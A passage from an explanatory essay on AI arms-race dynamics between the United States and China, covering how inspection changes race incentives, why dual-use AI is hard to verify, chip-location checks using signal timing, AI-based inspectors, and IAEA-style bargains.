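and B can safely stop. If the claim passes, the estimate rises to about 79%, and B has a much stronger reason to race. With these numbers the claim fails about two times in three, so inspection prevents most of the races, but it makes B more determined in the rest.

Experts disagree about whether such clarity would be good overall. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed is the danger, because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Emery-Xu's model supports Kreps if luck plays a large part in AI research or if one side turns out to be far ahead. It supports keeping two hostile states uncertain if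 they are nearly level and extra effort reliably brings success.

Inspecting AI is also difficult in practice. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare it with nuclear technology, which has a narrow use and needs large, distinctive plants. Armies and ordinary businesses can run the same AI on the same chips. To be sure what a data centre was doing, an inspector would have to see military and commercial secrets, which few governments would allow. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" with common rules to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on different hardware. Companies would join to get government contracts and keep access to large markets. A government could still cheat by running military software on civilian machines.

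Some simpler facts are easier to check. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back after t seconds, the chip is no further away than

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. A chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres. Several such measurements could show which country it is in, and sealed cameras could show that nobody had moved it. Together they would tell a rival how much computing power a project had, but not how good its algorithms were.

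Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest having an AI read the code and commands at a site and report only whether the developer is keeping to the agreement, so that no human inspector learns the secrets. Both governments would first have to trust the inspecting AI, and Arnold objects that it may not exist until after the dangerous systems do. The outside evaluators in Amodei's pacing plan already have access to one American company, but Chinese officials have little reason to rely on people that company let in.

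A leading state would also want something in return for opening its laboratories, and a trailing state would want something for holding back. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* studies a bargain in which the weaker side gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Many countries accepted such a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, giving up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power. Most of them were too far behind to win a race, but China is only about seven months behind in AI, so the United States would probably have to offer it much more.
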